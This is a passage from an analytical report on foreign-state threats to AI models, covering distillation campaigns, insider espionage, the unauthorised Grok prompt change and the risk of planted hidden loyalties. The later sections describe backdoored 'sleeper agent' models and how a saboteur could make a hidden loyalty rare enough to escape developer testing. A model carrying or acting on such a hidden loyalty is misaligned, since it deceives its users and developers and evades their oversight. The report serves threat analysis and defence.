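Investment might also affect what a company says in public, which is easier to observe than how it trains its models. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) criticises an Anthropic policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper discussed China at length but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The omission may only show that the subject was awkward, since Anthropic had been warning about China for years before it took Gulf money. A clearer sign of influence would be if Amodei reversed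 his opposition to large training clusters in the Gulf soon after a Gulf fund led an investment round.

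## Theft, copying and tampering: what the cases show

A government that can't buy or negotiate influence over a model can try to steal the model or tamper with it. It can copy some or all of the model's abilities by obtaining its weights or collecting many of its answers, but this doesn't change the version everyone else uses. Changing that version requires altering its training, weights or instructions.

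### The distillation campaigns

Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported that outsiders were distilling their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions on access from China and hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

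| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Coding, tool use, data analysis and images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers and "censorship-safe" wording |

Nearly all of this traffic targeted technical skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help its own models comply with Chinese censorship. Claude's answers to other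 people didn't change.

OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Google's security researchers described similar attempts against Gemini.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much the copying helped, which probably varies with the skill being copied and the developer copying it. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of FineWeb, the open training set described earlier. That would add little to pretraining but could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses far less text.

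### Washington's accusations and Beijing's replies

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American developers and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. The day before the memorandum, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions.

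The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in September. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

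The Chinese government rejected both accusations. In April a foreign ministry spokesman called the claims groundless, and the embassy in Washington said China took intellectual property seriously (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In September the commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to a report in the state-owned Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

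Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that doesn't address the accusation about fraudulent accounts. American developers are also in an awkward position to make the accusation, because they trained their own models on web text, often without asking its owners.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on account and network records that only the company and its partners have seen. But Reuters independently reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of American ones (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Together with the reports from three competing American companies, this makes it very likely that large-scale copying took place.

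There is much less evidence that the Chinese government directed the copying. Anthropic traced the accounts to companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. The American agencies alleged only that the government probably knew about it. The companies also had an obvious commercial reason to copy a better product.

### What copying does to the original

A developer can close an account or block access from a country, but it can't withdraw abilities that another company has already copied into its own model. Kratsios warned that copiers could also remove the original's security measures and the mechanisms meant to keep it politically neutral, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. That would affect people using a copy of Claude, but not people using Claude itself.

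Copying could still affect the original model indirectly, though it would not let a foreign government choose what that model says. A distilled model that anyone can download could give many governments a substitute for an American chatbot, which would strengthen their bargaining positions. Someone with stolen weights could study them privately for weaknesses that the original shares. Developers may also change their products to make copying harder. Anthropic, for example, has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

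The US government can also respond. In late November, US chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation threatened to delay new Chinese models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Insiders and intruders

The best-known insider case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged him with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China (Fortune, 2024). The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. For the espionage charge, the jury had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but the verdict doesn't show that Beijing recruited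 him or told him what to take.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The commentary also reports that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models in July 2025. Such access lets people use a model but doesn't by itself let them change it.

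In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had found the device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), and it dismissed him after his arrest. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the engineer is a Saudi national, but his nationality is not evidence that the Saudi government was involved.

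Saudi Arabia did, however, use an insider at Twitter. A federal jury convicted a former manager there of acting as a Saudi agent in a bribery scheme to obtain information about users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty*. The case shows that a state will pay an employee for access, though here it wanted private information, not changes to what Twitter showed people.

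AI developers now expect similar attempts. In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they are hired. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees.

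### Whether a state has altered a closed model

In these cases, the intruders and insiders took information, or allegedly tried to, and the distillers collected models' answers. None of the cases is a confirmed instance of a foreign state altering a closed model that other people use.

In May 2025, xAI's closed model Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's system message without permission and bypassed the company's normal review. An insider can therefore influence a model without changing its weights, though this case has no known link to a foreign state. The change reached a large public audience almost at once, but it was so clumsy that users noticed within hours and xAI quickly reversed it.

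A more skilful change might never come to light. A developer can see millions of suspicious requests arriving, but a subtle alteration to a model might look like an ordinary flaw. A developer that discovered foreign tampering would also have a strong commercial reason not to disclose it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence that tampering is rare, but weaker evidence than a similar lack would be for large-scale copying.

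### The argument for a hidden loyalty

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to favour a particular party and hidden this from its users and developer. Some people worry that a foreign state could plant one through an employee, or through a supplier of software or training data whose systems it had compromised. Unlike planting text on the web, neither route would depend on the developer collecting the right pages.

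The argument holds only if the model acts on its loyalty just occasionally. If a model praised Beijing whenever the Malaysian student asked about Taiwan, many people would notice. If it gave slightly worse advice to one foreign ministry, or left a weakness in software it wrote for one company, probably nobody would connect the failures. In 2024 Anthropic researchers and others built "sleeper agents", experimental models with backdoors like those in the 250-document experiment. The backdoors survived the standard safety training the researchers then applied.

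Developers also use their models to write code and to help train later models. AI Frontiers warns that if someone corrupted such a model, the damage could spread to its successors. A successful hidden loyalty would be the only channel that reaches every user, can target one subject or customer, and is very hard to detect.

### The main doubts

Access controls and code review make tampering harder. An employee who can read a file often can't change it, and large developers normally require a colleague to review changes to important code, so a state might need several insiders, or one with unusual authority. But xAI's review failed in May 2025, and many of the precautions that Constantin describes, such as separate meeting rooms and restricted buildings, keep secrets from leaking but do less to stop a trusted engineer from making a harmful change.

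Testing before release might also expose a hidden loyalty. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that developers, who have full access, are better placed to find a loyalty than outside auditors without it. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a real saboteur could try to make the behaviour rarer and so harder to detect, though this would also give the state less influence.

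Developers replace their models every few months, so a planted loyalty may not last. A loyalty planted in post-training would normally disappear when the developer pretrained a new model from scratch and used fresh examples. The sleeper agents kept their behaviour through further training of the same model, but passing it to a new model is harder. A loyalty could last only if the developer reused the data containing it or trained the new model on the corrupted model's outputs. Otherwise the state would have to repeat the operation with each release and risk discovery each time.

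Being caught tampering would also have much worse consequences for a state than distillation has had. The state would lose its insider, invite sanctions and give customers everywhere a reason to distrust products linked to it. A spy in OpenAI's training team could instead steal research for years without touching a model. That seems a better use of such a rare source for most governments, and it may be the strongest reason to doubt that they often attempt tampering. This could change in a war, when a state might accept being caught in return for one large act of sabotage.

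### What security levels can tell outsiders

Because there are so few cases, people often turn to assessments of how well developers protect themselves. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale with five levels of security for model weights. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 2 is meant to stop professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations.

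Google wrote in its documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, that its security was "aligned with RAND SL2" (level 2). According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter.

If these ratings are right, the most capable governments could probably steal the weights of a leading American model with enough effort. The lack of a confirmed theft therefore doesn't prove that defences are strong. The ratings also don't show that any government has tried, or that one has secretly succeeded.

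The ratings are less informative about hidden loyalties. The scale covers tampering with weights as well as theft, but a saboteur who gets in must still make a change that works, passes the developer's tests and lasts long enough to be useful. A security level is a poor guide to whether a saboteur could do this. It is also a poor guide to how well a developer protects instructions like the ones someone changed at xAI, which are separate from the weights.

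Experts can also compare their estimates of theft risk with real intrusions, prosecutions and distillation campaigns, but for sabotage they have mostly laboratory experiments. These experiments show that a hidden behaviour is possible when the researchers control the whole training process. AI Frontiers discusses both risks, illustrating theft with a real intrusion and sabotage with experiments. The experiments are a reasonable basis for paying for defences, since the harm could be severe, but not for putting a precise probability on a foreign state having already sabotaged a model.

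Mandatory reporting may not fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if the changes result in death or injury. If a foreign government altered a model to describe its president more favourably, the law would not require the developer to report it.
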